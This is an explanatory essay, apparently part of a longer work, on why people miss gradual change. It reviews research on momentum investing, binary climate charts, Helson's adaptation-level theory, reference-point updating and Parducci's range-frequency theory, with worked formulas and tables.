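Inattention is one of several explanations for momentum. Da and colleagues found evidence against another, that investors hurry to sell shares that have made them a profit and keep those that have lost money. This would hold down the price of winners and prop up the price of losers for a while. After gradual news, buyers predominated among past winners and sellers among past losers, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Analysts also made larger forecasting errors after gradual news, though they had no profits or losses of their own to protect.

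Goyal, Jegadeesh and Subrahmanyam (2022), in *What Explains Momentum?*, compared five explanations using data from 22 developed and 27 emerging markets between 1993 and 2020. They left out the United States, where most of the explanations came from, and used the measures earlier researchers had chosen.

| Explanation | How the researchers measured it | Result outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
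| Overconfident investors trust their own information too much and push prices too far | Book value relative to market value; share turnover | Some support from book value, but inconsistent; none from turnover |
| News spreads slowly from one investor to another | Number of analysts, allowing for company size | Momentum was stronger with more analysts, the opposite of the prediction |
| Investors think a share is expensive when it nears its highest price of the past year | Current price relative to that high | Very little support |
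| Recent winners have become riskier, and investors demand higher returns for risk | Production costs; volatility of returns | No support |
| Investors overlook news that arrives in small pieces | Information discreteness | Support in developed and emerging markets, and in both halves of the period |

The researchers divided shares into thirds by *ID*. In developed markets, momentum profits were about 6 percentage points higher in the most gradual third than in the most sudden third. In emerging markets, they were about 9 points higher. The profits did not reverse later, which counts against explanations based on overconfidence or on trend-chasing funds temporarily pushing prices too far.

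The result for analysts also fits poorly with the inattention account. If momentum arises because nobody is adding up the small items, one would expect it to be weaker where there are more analysts. *Empirical determinants of momentum* (2025), the published version of the study, still reports the most reliable support for underreaction to small pieces of news, but it also reports secondary support for overconfidence. Both could contribute to momentum. None of these studies observed what investors were paying attention to, so the evidence for inattention remains indirect, though it has held up well in previously untested markets.

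### Lake ice and winter temperatures

The way a chart presents a trend can also affect how large it seems. The idea for one set of experiments came from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account, describes how Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, talked to long-term residents and searched local newspaper archives. The town had escaped floods and wildfires, but people were sad that they could no longer skate on the lake. Liu and her colleagues wondered whether slow warming is easier to appreciate from a yes-or-no record, such as whether a lake froze, than from a list of temperatures.

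In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this with 799 Americans and analysed data from 766 of them. Each participant saw one graph of a fictional town from 1939 to 2019, which showed either the average temperature each winter or whether the lake had frozen. The researchers made the graphs in 18 pairs, matched so that the year had the same correlation with the temperature as with the lake's state.

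| Rating from 1 to 10 | Saw temperatures | Saw lake records |
|---|---|---|
| How much climate change had affected the town | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| How much the temperature had changed | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| How much the frequency of freezing had changed | 6.4 | 7.5 |

People who saw the lake records perceived a larger temperature change than people who saw the temperatures themselves. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a difference in perceived impact of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time.

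However, the temperature group had noticed the warming. Its average rating of 6.6 out of 10 was well above "not affected at all", and the lake group still gave higher ratings when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures. The groups differed in how serious they judged a change to be after noticing it.

### A sudden shift that never happened

Liu and colleagues propose that yes-or-no records create the illusion of a sudden shift. They asked another 398 people whether their graph contained a point that deviated markedly from the usual pattern. The underlying trends were steady, but 73% of those who saw lake records and 56% of those who saw temperatures reported such a point. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year it occurred.

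The researchers explain this with a statistical model that looks for the most likely date of a shift. For each year *i* it calculates

*P*(shift at *i* | data) ∝ *P*(data | shift at *i*) × *P*(shift at *i*)

The last term is the same for every year, because the model starts by treating a shift as equally likely in any year. The middle term is large when the years before *i* are alike, the years after *i* are alike, and the two groups differ. For temperatures, the model allows the average to change at *i* and assumes that individual winters scatter around it. A few mild winters fall within that scatter, so the model treats them as ordinary variation and spreads the probability of a shift over many years. When the researchers set the assumed scatter far below its actual level, the model assigned higher probabilities to particular dates.

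The model makes no separate allowance for scatter in a record of whether a lake froze. If the lake freezes in 90% of winters, the chance of three winters in a row without ice is 1 in 1,000. If the probability of freezing has dropped to 50%, the chance is 1 in 8. Three such winters are strong evidence that the probability has changed, and the model gives the first of them as the likely date of the change. But the model includes only sudden shifts, so it cannot show that a change was gradual. It helps explain why people agree on a date more than why they think there was a shift at all.

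The illusion probably explains only a small part of the higher ratings. In the lake group, people who reported a shift rated the impact of climate change at 7.95 on average, and the others rated it at 6.95. If 56% of the lake group had reported a shift instead of 73%, the group's average would have been about 0.17 lower. That is roughly a fifth of the 0.8 difference between the two groups, even if seeing a shift raised the ratings. A yes-or-no question might understate the effect because it doesn't measure how sharp a shift looked, and shifts in the lake record could have looked sharper.

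Matching the graphs by correlation might explain some of the rest, because graphs with equal correlations can show different amounts of warming. For a steady trend with a correlation of 0.47, the chance of the lake freezing has to fall from about 91% to 9% over the period. Suppose the lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below a fixed point in the middle of the trend, and winter temperatures follow a bell curve around the trend. The matching temperature graph would then imply a smaller fall, from about 82% to 18%. If so, the people who inferred more warming from the lake records were partly right.

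Lake records also describe something people care about, so the researchers tested whether this mattered. They showed 200 people the same yes-or-no data, labelled either as "froze" and "did not freeze" or as winters below and above 29 °F. The labels explained part of the effect when the trend was unclear, but made little difference when the trend was clear.

A further experiment with 247 participants used real records from five lakes and found a similar difference in perceived impact (7.8 for freezing and 6.7 for temperature). The researchers picked the lakes with the strongest trends in freezing and used whatever temperatures had been recorded nearby. The real data makes the graphs more realistic, but choosing the lakes this way makes the comparison less fair than in the first experiment.

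### Whether a yes-or-no chart is honest

One objection to such charts is that they persuade people partly by giving them a false belief, since most viewers come away thinking that something changed abruptly. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* defends the method by arguing that the two kinds of data reflect equivalent trends and that nobody has selected the data to mislead. That is a reasonable defence of the data, but viewers are still left with a mistaken impression. The experiments also don't show which group judged the impact more accurately, because the town was fictional and there is no correct answer to how affected it was.

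A yes-or-no chart can also hide a real change. If a town's winters warmed from 10 to 20 °F, its lake would still freeze every year and the chart would show no change. The method works when the trend crosses a threshold that matters to people, such as ice thick enough for skating. NOMIS Foundation's *How to break through climate apathy* suggests that the popular "Show Your Stripes" graphics are compelling because they also present continuous temperature data in a more binary form.

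All of these participants saw data on about 80 winters at once, in a two-minute study, whereas someone who lives beside a lake sees one winter a year and has to remember the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues leave open whether residents would get used to the loss of ice as readily as they get used to warmer weather, and whether seeing the trend more clearly would lead anyone to act.

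## Adaptation-level theory: judging by a moving average

How mild a winter seems depends partly on the winters a person is used to. The American psychologist Harry Helson tried to express this kind of dependence as a formula. He began with colour vision in the 1930s, extended the theory to lifted weights in 1947, and argued in *Adaptation-Level Theory* (1964) that it applied to almost everything people judge. *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) follows the idea from colour vision into behavioural psychology and eventually economics.

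The adaptation level is the point on a scale that a person judges neutral, such as a weight that seems neither heavy nor light. Helson treated it as a weighted average of three kinds of stimuli. Focal stimuli are the ones the person is judging. Background stimuli are others present at the time, such as a heavy bottle that she lifts between the weights she has to judge. Residual stimuli are everything else that affects her judgment, chiefly her past experience. The formula is

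ln *AL* = *p* ln *X* + *q* ln *B* + *r* ln *R*

where *X* is the geometric mean of the focal stimuli, *B* is the background stimulus and *R* is the residual. The shares *p*, *q* and *r* add up to 1. Because the formula averages logarithms, ratios matter and differences don't.

The judgment *J* of a stimulus *x* then depends on how far it lies from the adaptation level:

*J* = *c* × ln(*x* / *AL*)

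Walter Michels and Helson proposed this revision of Fechner's law in 1949. It replaces the faintest stimulus a person can detect with the adaptation level. A positive *J* means "heavy", a negative one means "light", and zero means "medium".

Suppose a person judges weights of 200, 250, 300, 350 and 400 g, whose geometric mean is 291 g. The shares are 0.5 for the weights, 0.3 for a bottle she lifts between them and 0.2 for the residual, which is 250 g. (The shares and the residual are invented for the example.) If the bottle weighs 900 g, ln *AL* = 0.5 ln 291 + 0.3 ln 900 + 0.2 ln 250 = 5.98, so the adaptation level is 396 g. The table compares this with two lighter bottles.

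| Background bottle | Adaptation level | The 300 g weight is | Predicted judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 g | 199 g | 51% above it | Heavy |
| 300 g | 285 g | 5% above it | About medium |
| 900 g | 396 g | 24% below it | Light |

Past experience works the same way. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) explain in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* that someone who has mostly lifted light objects has a low adaptation level and finds a given object heavier than other people do. A period of heavy lifting raises the level, and the same object may then seem light.

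### Colour, brightness and weight

The theory grew out of an effect that Helson described in 1938. He lit grey papers with strong light of nearly a single wavelength. Under red light, some papers of medium reflectance still looked grey, lighter ones looked red, and darker ones looked blue-green, the complementary colour. Which papers looked grey depended on the background.

The psychology blog post *methods of adaptation level* (2014) reproduces Helson's formula for the adaptation level. The formula gives the background three times as much influence as the average of the papers and multiplies the result by a constant. If the papers reflect 20% of the light on average and the constant is 1, the adaptation level is 57% on a pale background that reflects 80%, and 7% on a dark one that reflects 5%. A paper reflecting 30% is below the first level and above the second, so it should look blue-green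 on the pale background and red on the dark one.

Psychologists studied how lifting an extra weight, or anchor, shifts judgments of other weights. *Minimally Effective Interpolated Stimuli in Weight Discrimination* (Bell and Baggett, 1970) reviews the early results. In 1933 Carroll Pratt had people lift a 100 g standard and then compare it with a weight of 92, 100 or 108 g. They called the second weight heavy more often when they lifted a 15 g weight in between. Helson found in 1947 that a 5 g anchor shifted judgments of weights between 200 and 400 g, but a 0.5 g anchor did not. He suggested that half a gram is negligible beside the weight of the hand that lifts it.

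Bell and Baggett tested this explanation with 24 American soldiers, who each held one arm still, palm up, through an opening in a screen. The experimenters placed mercury-filled bottles of 100 to 300 g on the palm, and the soldiers rated each one on a nine-step scale from "very very light" to "very very heavy". When the soldiers had nothing to lift, even a 0.5 g piece of cardboard placed on the palm between bottles shifted their judgments (*p* < 0.01). This is consistent with Helson's explanation, but it isn't a clean test, because Bell and Baggett also used lighter weights than he had. They tried to isolate the effect of the hand by having the soldiers lift an empty hand between bottles, but this made no reliable difference, and most of the soldiers admitted that they hadn't taken that part seriously.

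Other results contradict the formula. Muzafer Sherif and colleagues varied the weight of the anchor in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* (1958). Anchors far above the series, up to 347 g, made the other weights seem lighter, as Helson's theory predicts. But an anchor equal to the heaviest weight in the series made them seem heavier. The formula predicts the opposite, because such an anchor should raise the adaptation level. The pull towards the anchor resembles serial dependence.

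### What vision science has kept

Modern research supports the idea that the visual system codes many things as departures from a norm. Webster, Werner and Field, in *Adaptation and the Phenomenology of Perception*, explain why this is efficient. A neuron can signal only a limited number of levels. Light intensity varies by a factor of about 300 within a scene, but by about 10¹⁴ between scenes over a day. A neuron that covered the whole range would be silent or saturated most of the time, so a neuron that adjusts to the current average and signals differences from it works better.

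Webster and colleagues imagine two identical people in rooms that differ only in their average colour, one white and the other red. Each person's colour receptors adjust until their average responses are the same in both rooms. If the adjustment were complete, both people would report a colourless room. But if they could suddenly look through each other's eyes, they would disagree, because what looks white to the person in the red room looks red to the other.

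*Visual Adaptation* (Webster, 2015) reviews evidence that adaptation occurs at many levels, from the receptors in the eye to brain areas that respond to faces. Looking at one kind of face for a while changes the apparent gender, expression or identity of the next face. People also adapt to blur, glossy surfaces and how open a landscape looks. But they don't adapt to every pattern they can see. Staring at certain coloured stripes makes later black-and-white stripes look tinted, but many other pairings of colour and shape have no such aftereffect, even when the pairing is obvious to the viewer.

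Two findings rule out a single moving average. First, adapting to a stimulus does not always make it look more neutral. People who adapt to a colour come to see it as closer to grey, as Helson's theory requires. But when they adapt to the fineness of a striped pattern, that pattern looks the same as before, and only finer and coarser patterns look different. Second, an aftereffect can return after it has been cancelled. If a person looks for a long time at lines tilted clockwise and then briefly at lines tilted the other way, the brief exposure cancels the aftereffect of the long one, but the first aftereffect later returns by itself. A single average would contain no trace of the earlier tilt once the brief exposure had brought it back to neutral, so at least two processes must be adapting at different speeds.

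These speeds vary enormously. Exposure to motion for 25 milliseconds can produce an aftereffect, while colour vision takes months to readjust after a cataract is removed. Recordings of neurons also show adaptation over several timescales. *A power law describes the magnitude of adaptation in neural populations* (2023) reports that in the primary visual cortex, a power law relates the size of a group of neurons' responses in one visual environment to the size of the group's responses in another.

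The lens of the eye yellows steadily over decades, but people seldom notice, and the light that looks white to them barely changes. The visual system compensates for the yellowing, though small errors in colour appearance remain. It is better at restoring how things look than at restoring the ability to detect faint differences, which depends on how much information reaches the brain. So a person's neutral point can closely follow a decline even though she doesn't recover some of what she has lost.

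### Changed perception or changed words

In 1958 S. S. Stevens, whose experiments on brightness and electric shock had challenged Fechner, objected that Helson was confusing changes in perception with changes in how people use words. When eyes adapt to the dark, perception itself changes. But someone who calls a mouse large and an elephant small has only adjusted the words to the kind of animal, and doesn't see the mouse as bigger. Many shifts in the adaptation level might be scale recalibration of this sort.

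Bell and Baggett's experiment illustrates the problem. One of the soldiers' anchors was a 700 g bottle. A soldier who wanted to keep "very very heavy" for that bottle would have had to describe the others in lighter terms, even if they felt the same as before. The experiment recorded only his words, so it can't show whether his perception had changed.

A better test has people compare two things directly. Suppose someone stares at a red patch on the left of a screen while the right side stays grey, and then sees identical grey patches on both sides. If the left patch looks greener, the person can't just have redefined "green", because a new definition would apply to both patches. Colour aftereffects appear in tests of this kind, and they begin with measurable changes in the eye's receptors. For faces, Webster cites recordings from neurons in the human brain whose shifts in response closely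 matched what people reported seeing. Stevens's objection therefore fails for much of vision.

Pratt's experiment suggests that a change in what people mean by "heavy" isn't the whole explanation for weights either. His participants compared the second weight with the first, so such a change would not have biased the comparison. Lifting a 15 g weight in between must have altered how the second weight felt, how they remembered the first, or how they compared the two.

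Numbers, like words, can shift in meaning, even when they refer to objective units such as pounds. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that this explains why people's estimates drift towards a number they have just considered. After thinking about something that weighs 5 pounds, a person feels that 1,000 pounds is a lot, so she picks a smaller number for a giraffe's weight even though she imagines the same animal as before. In support, they found that considering a number changed how people used that scale but did not affect related judgments on similar scales. A later paper, *Anchoring without scale distortion*, again found that estimates drifted towards an earlier number. However, the number people had considered immediately before the estimate had little effect, which is hard to reconcile with Frederick and Mochon's explanation. Researchers therefore have to check for recalibration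 in each case rather than assume it whenever a rating moves.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers usually can't show people two versions of their lives side by side. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues described an alternative. Respondents rate their own situation, then use the same scale to rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Everyone reads the same vignettes, so differences in the ratings indicate differences in how people use the scale.

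Suppose the bank customer who gave her bank 7 out of 10 in both 2015 and 2025 also rated an imaginary bank that answers the phone within ten minutes and corrects mistakes within a week. She gave it 7 in 2015 and 9 in 2025. Her own bank used to match the imaginary one and now falls below it, although its rating hasn't changed. King and colleagues' simplest correction replaces each person's rating with its position relative to their ratings of such descriptions, called vignettes: below the lowest, level with it, between two of them, and so on.

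They applied the method by asking people how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. Respondents in China claimed more say than respondents in Mexico, where voters had recently removed a party that had governed for 71 years. Comparing respondents' answers with their ratings of the vignettes reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below the least powerful person in the vignettes, a man without clean drinking water who could not vote and suffered in silence.

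The correction assumes that people apply the same standard to themselves as to the vignettes, and that everyone understands each vignette to describe the same situation. The evidence for these assumptions is mixed. In a 2011 study, Arthur van Soest and colleagues asked Irish students to rate their own drinking and that of imaginary people. Using the vignettes to correct the students' ratings of themselves brought those ratings closer to the number of drinks the students reported. In the same year, Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions on older people in England who had rated their own memory and mobility. They rejected both, though a weaker test did not rule out the first assumption for memory.

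Even when the assumptions hold, vignettes can't settle Stevens's question. The bank customer might give the description a 9 because "9" now means "good for a bank nowadays". Or her reference point may have moved, so that she really does think a ten-minute wait is excellent service. Either change would raise her rating of the vignette. The vignette therefore shows that her bank has declined relative to a fixed description, but not whether she minds the decline less.

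### A formula that can fit any result

Another objection is that Helson's theory does not fix the shares *p*, *q* and *r* in advance, so researchers choose values that match their results. The residual is an even bigger problem because nobody can measure all of a person's past experience with weights.

Suppose an experimenter runs the session with the 900 g bottle and finds that the neutral point is 330 g instead of the predicted 396 g. She can make the formula fit perfectly by keeping the shares as they were and concluding that the residual was 100 g instead of 250 g. Another residual would have fitted a neutral point of 450 g, so a single session can't be evidence against the theory if the residual is free to vary.

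An experimenter can test the same person in two sessions with different anchors. If her residual, *R*, and the shares stay constant, *R* cancels out of the ratio of the two adaptation levels. For anchors that differ by a factor of ten, that ratio is 10 to the power *q*, whatever her past experience. In the example *q* is 0.3, so replacing the 900 g bottle with the 90 g one should halve her adaptation level. The experimenter could estimate *q* from two bottles and then predict the result for a third.

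Bell and Baggett's light anchors come close to such a test, since 5 g and 0.5 g also differ by a factor of ten. If *q* were 0.3, the neutral point should have been half as high with the lighter anchor, but they found no significant difference. With 24 people they could have missed a small difference, though halving the neutral point would be a large effect. The formula could fit these results if *q* were smaller for very light anchors, and it could fit Sherif's experiment, where the anchor shifted judgments the wrong way, if *q* were negative there. But if *q* can take a new value for each anchor, the formula no longer predicts anything. A single average also leaves out the shape of the distribution of past stimuli, which affects judgments separately.

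### Slow change under a moving average

The theory that survives is narrower than Helson's general law. For colour, blur and some other visual attributes, the neutral point moves towards the average of recent input, and researchers can often measure how far and how fast. The anchor experiments with lifted weights show that context affects judgments, but not that one formula describes how. For the quality of a court or a person's privacy, there is no physical scale to put into the formula and no known receptor that adapts, so the adaptation level is only an analogy for how standards might change. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell similarly extended the idea to happiness in 1971.

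It is still useful because it shows what would have to be true for a slow decline to escape judgment. The courier's bag grows heavier by 1% a day. If her adaptation level is the geometric mean of the previous nine days' bags, it lags five days behind, so today's bag is always about 5% above neutral, whether it weighs 11 kg or 40 kg. If the bag had doubled overnight, it would have been 100% above neutral on the first morning. In this model, the strength of the judgment depends on the speed of the change and not on its total size, as in the boiling frog story.

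This result holds only if every part of the average moves. Suppose that 80% of her standard follows the recent bags and the other 20% stays at the original 10 kg, because she remembers her first week or because a colleague still carries the old load. The bag is then 10% above neutral after 30 days and 20% above after 70 days, when it has doubled in weight. The gap keeps growing, so she eventually objects, though later than she would without adaptation.

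## How fast the reference point moves after gains and losses

If a courier's load grows slowly, whether she ever objects depends on how fast her standard adjusts. Helson's formula describes what goes into a standard but not how quickly each new experience changes it. Economists and psychologists have tried to measure that speed, mostly by asking people about share prices.

### A rule for updating

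The following rule is an illustration, not a finding. Suppose that a town's bus service scores 100 on some scale of quality and loses *d* points a year. A passenger compares it with a reference point that also starts at 100. Each year the reference point closes a share *a* of the gap between itself and the service, and then the service loses another *d* points. In year *n* the gap is

gap = *d* × (1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ) / *a*

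The gap levels off at *d*/*a*, because at that size the reference point falls by *d* points a year, as fast as the service does. If *a* is zero, the reference point never moves and the gap is *d* × *n*. The table shows what happens if the service loses 1 point a year and the passenger notices a gap of 10 points.

| Share of the gap closed each year | Gap levels off at | Passenger notices in | Quality by then |
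|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Year 10 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 20 points | Year 14 | 86 |
| 0.08 | 12.5 points | Year 20 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 5 points | Never | |

A slow decline therefore goes unnoticed forever only if *d*/*a* stays below her threshold. With *a* at 0.2, she would notice a fall of 3 points a year in year 5. If the service lost 40 points overnight, she would notice at once, but after seven years the gap would have shrunk below 10 points and she would regard the poor service as normal. If it lost the same 40 points at 1 point a year, the gap would never reach 5. These results all depend on the value of *a*.

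### Gains and losses on a share

The rule uses the same *a* for improvements and declines. To test whether people adapt equally to both, Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2007), in *Reference Point Adaptation*, asked American finance students to imagine buying a share for $30. Of these, 138 imagined that it rose to $36 the next month, and gave the price this month that would make them just as happy again. Someone whose reference point was still $30 would answer $36, and someone whose reference point had moved to $36 would answer $42. The average answer was $40.24, so the researchers concluded that the reference point had risen by $4.24. Another 141 students imagined a fall to $24 and gave the price that would make them just as sad again. Their average answer was $21.49, which implies that the reference point had fallen by only $2.51.

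In a second design, students traded for money. They held shares bought at $20 that had since risen to $26 or fallen to $14, and a coin toss would raise or lower the price by $4. Before the toss, each student named the lowest price at which they would sell. A random draw then set the buyer's offer, and the sale went ahead if the offer met that price, so nobody could gain by naming a false one. People tend to take risks to escape a loss and to play safe when they are ahead. The researchers used a formula for this tendency to infer a reference point from each asking price.

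The same team repeated both designs with students in the United States, China and South Korea in *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation* (2008), using similar figures in local currency.

| Experiment | Participants | Shift after a $6 gain | Shift after a $6 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, United States | 279 | $4.24 | $2.51 |
| Paid trading, United States | 100 | $5.75 | $5.13 |
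| Questionnaire, three countries | 249 | $5.33 | $3.67 |
| Paid trading, three countries | 244 | $6.64 | $5.30 |

Arkes and colleagues suggest that people adjust their reference points partly to feel better. The first dollar above the reference point pleases more than the sixth, so someone who resets it after a gain can enjoy the next gain in full. Resetting it after a loss means accepting the loss as final, and the next loss will hurt more. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarises separate experiments in which 60 to 95 business students also updated their reference points more for winning investments than for losing ones. Those researchers' explanation is that investors with a loss keep their attention on the price they paid because they want to break even.

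### Two doubts about the asymmetry

The questionnaire calculation assumes that happiness depends on the number of dollars gained or lost. If the students thought in percentages, they would be equally happy whenever the price was the same multiple of their reference point. The price first rose to 1.2 times the purchase price, so $40.24 implies a reference point of $33.53, which is $3.53 above the purchase price. In the loss case it first fell to 0.8 times the purchase price, so $21.49 implies a reference point of $26.86, a drop of $3.14. The difference between the shifts after gains and losses shrinks from $1.73 to $0.39. In the three-country questionnaire, the reference point rises by $4.44 and falls by $4.59, so it no longer moves more after gains.

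The paid experiments have a different problem. In the three-country study, the average calculated reference point after the rise was $26.64, although the share was worth only $26, which is odd if the reference point was moving from $20 to $26. After the fall it was $14.70, above the current price by almost the same amount. A seller who had forgotten the purchase price and asked for the same small premium each time would produce this pattern, and it would appear in the calculation as a larger shift after gains.

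The researchers tried 56 combinations of assumptions about how people value gains and losses, and reference points moved further after gains in all of them. But every calculation used the same asking prices, so this check can't rule out a general habit of asking for more. The formula they had estimated from other students' choices also gave a solution for only 20 to 30% of the answers, so they had to use a more sharply curved one. The researchers' account fits the American results better than the pooled ones. The Americans' reference point was 62 cents above the current price after the rise and $1.08 above it after the fall, as one would expect if they had been slower to accept the loss.

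### Which past prices count

A more direct method is to ask people for their reference point. Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007), in *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, had 55 students in Mannheim imagine buying a share just before a holiday during which they could watch its price but not trade. The students saw 63 price histories and, for each, named the selling price that would leave them neither happy nor unhappy.

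Three of the price histories began and ended at €200. The average neutral price was €202.22 when the price stayed at €200 throughout, €208.33 when it rose temporarily to €250, and €198.07 when it fell temporarily to €150. The temporary gain moved the reference point up by €6.11, and the temporary loss moved it down by €4.15. This is better evidence of an asymmetry than the trading experiments provide, because a habit of naming high prices would also have raised the answer for the flat history. But the difference is less than €2, and the researchers compared each history with the flat one without testing whether the sizes of the two shifts differed.

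Across all the histories, the purchase price received about 50% of the weight, the current price 30%, and all the prices in between 20%. The published version, *Reference-Point Formation and Updating* (2011), adds that the weights on the prices in between do not decay with age. This contradicts the rule for the bus passenger, in which the starting point counts for a little less every year. If *a* is 0.2, the original quality of the service would make up only about 1% of her standard after 20 years.

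If she weighted the past as the students did, a fall of 1 point a year would lower her reference point by 0.4 points a year, with 0.3 coming from the current quality and 0.1 from the average of the years in between. The gap would grow by 0.6 points a year without limit, and she would notice in year 17.

The students differed, however, with sixteen relying mainly on the purchase price, eight mainly on the current price, and thirty on a mixture. People like those eight would be most likely to miss a slow decline. The purchase price may also be unusually memorable because it marks a decision the investor made. Bus passengers have no equivalent, and someone who moves to the town in year 15 never experienced the better service.

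### Expectations as reference points

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected, which may differ from anything they have experienced. On this theory, if a passenger reads and believes a five-year plan of cuts, her reference point falls in advance and she feels no loss when the cuts arrive, however large they are. Another passenger, promised an improvement of 1 point a year, could feel 10 points short after a decade of unchanged service. Slowness would then matter mainly because it gives people time to expect further decline.

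Experiments testing the theory have produced conflicting results. Sprenger and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* that this is because the theory predicts opposite reactions from people who give more weight to losses and those who give more weight to gains, so the reactions can cancel out in an average. When the researchers separated the two groups, the results matched the theory's central predictions in both the first experiment and an exact replication.

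### Slow losses and slow gains

If reference points move less after losses, people should find a slow loss easier to notice than an equally slow gain. Suppose the bus passenger's reference point closes 12% of the gap each year when the service improves and 7% when it gets worse, roughly the ratio in the first questionnaire. If the service improved by 1 point a year, the gap would never exceed 8.3 points, which is too small for her to notice. With an equally slow decline, the gap would become large enough for her to notice in year 17.

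This goes against the frog story, in which people miss decline, but does not refute it, because a reference point that moves less after losses may still move fast enough to hide them. In the first questionnaire, the reference point closed 42% of the gap in an imagined month. If it closed 42% of the remaining gap every month, it would catch up almost completely within a year, and a decline spread over decades would leave hardly any gap. Such fast adaptation is hard to reconcile with the weight the Mannheim students gave to the purchase price, or with the lasting unhappiness that follows some losses.

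Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. It affects how much a gap matters, whereas the speed of updating affects how long it lasts. If a shortfall of 5 points bothered the passenger as much as a surplus of 10 pleased her, her threshold for declines might be 5. With *a* at 0.05, she would then object in year 6 instead of year 14.

People vary in loss aversion too. American students in the three-country study wanted a possible win 1.89 times the possible loss before they would risk losing $25 on a coin toss, and Chinese and Korean students wanted 1.55 times. But in *Loss Attitudes in the US Population*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues found that about half of a representative sample of 2,000 Americans were loss tolerant, meaning they gave gains more weight than losses.

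Mellers and Yin (2023) report in *Reference Point Theory* that studies asking people to rate pleasure and pain have also given mixed results. Losses had the stronger effect in some studies, gains did in others, and in others the two were about equal. One proposed explanation is that people may not feel neutral at their reference point. If so, the price that left the Mannheim students neither happy nor unhappy was not quite their reference point.

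None of these experiments reproduced a slow decline. Arkes and colleagues used a single jump of 20 or 30% in a share price, and the longest history in the Mannheim study had ten prices, which a student could view in seconds. The months between prices were imaginary, and the longest real delay in the trading experiments was about half an hour. The results show how far the reference point shifts per jump, but nobody can convert that into the fraction of the gap it closes per year. In *A Dynamic Model of Investment Decision Making*, Lee, Kräussl and colleagues treat adaptation to losses as continuing with every new piece of information about a share. If so, a single measurement after one fall would understate how far the reference point eventually moves.

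The participants also always knew the exact price, so the experiments did not test whether people notice a change. A bus passenger, by contrast, has to work out from late arrivals and crowded seats whether the service has become worse.

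## Judging by rank and range

A passenger judging whether this year's bus service is poor can ask where it ranks among the past several years, rather than compare it with a single level. The American psychologist Allen Parducci built range-frequency theory on that idea in the 1960s, as an alternative to Helson's weighted average. In 1960 he and two colleagues had found that the stimulus people judged neutral lay between the midpoint of the range and the median of the series they had seen, rather than at the average. The median is the value with as many stimuli above it as below.

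Parducci concluded that people combine two comparisons. One is the position of a value *x* between the lowest and highest values they have in mind, and the other is its rank among all of those values:

*R* = (*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

*F* = (rank − 1) / (*N* − 1)

*J* = *w* × *R* + (1 − *w*) × *F*

The worst value has the lowest rank, and *N* is the number of values. The judgment *J* runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. In many experiments the weight *w* is about 0.5, so range and rank matter about equally.

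The table applies the formula to a year in which the bus service scores 80 out of 100.

| Years the passenger has in mind | *R* | *F* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 80, 85, 90, 100 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 40, 80, 85 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 40, 50, 60, 80, 85 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

In the first row she judges the service slightly below neutral. When she forgets the two best years, her rating of the same service rises to 0.69, and if she also has two poor years in mind, it rises to 0.82. So a service can seem to improve because people have forgotten its good years.

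### Equal averages, different judgments

Range-frequency theory predicts that total satisfaction depends on how events are spread around their average. If people instead judge events by their distance from the average, the pleasant and unpleasant distances always cancel out, so the spread can't affect total satisfaction. Take the values 20, 24, 26, 28 and 52, which average 30. Most of them lie near the bottom of the range, and range-frequency theory gives an average *J* of 0.41. The values 8, 32, 34, 36 and 40 also average 30, but most lie near the top, and the average *J* is 0.59.

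In *Intrapersonal and Social Comparison Determinants of Happiness*, Smith, Diener and Wedell (1989) tested this with 158 students, who imagined receiving test scores or tips. Some saw a set of mostly low values with a few high ones. Others saw a set of mostly high values with a few low ones, which had the same average but a lower maximum. The students rated their satisfaction with individual values on a scale from 1 to 11, and the researchers averaged each set's ratings.

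| Whose scores or tips | Mostly low, a few high | Mostly high, a few low |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 5.88 | 6.41 |
| A group of students' | 5.58 | 6.32 |

Both differences were statistically significant, and they contradict the idea that people judge against an average. When the students judged their own imaginary record as a whole, they again preferred the mostly high one (6.72 against 6.13). *Being paid relatively well most of the time* reports the same preference for payments.

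A few excellent experiences therefore make ordinary ones less satisfying. People don't seem to plan for this. In a 1975 study by Philip Brickman, most participants who had to spread $120 over 24 days chose to spend little on most days and splurge on a few. None chose to spend more on most days and little on a few, although other participants rated that pattern highest.

In 1968 Parducci reported in *Scientific American* that satisfaction depends on how outcomes are spread, even when their averages are equal. He also reported that people rated a misdeed more leniently when it was listed with much worse acts. This second result does less to distinguish the theories, because adding worse acts changes the average as well as the ranks. It suggests that minor offences will look worse as serious ones become rare, which resembles the widening of categories that other researchers have since studied.

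More recent experiments suggest limits to this leniency. *Reluctance to Downplay* (Geiser, Silver and Small, 2025) reports seven experiments with 6,075 American adults. People who judged a lesser wrong before a worse one condemned the worse one more strongly. Those who judged the worse one first distinguished less between the two, and often condemned them equally. The researchers' explanation is that calling an act less bad can sound like excusing it. In a gradual moral decline, each offence would be worse than the last, and this is the order in which people readily express stronger condemnation.

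### Value from yes-or-no comparisons

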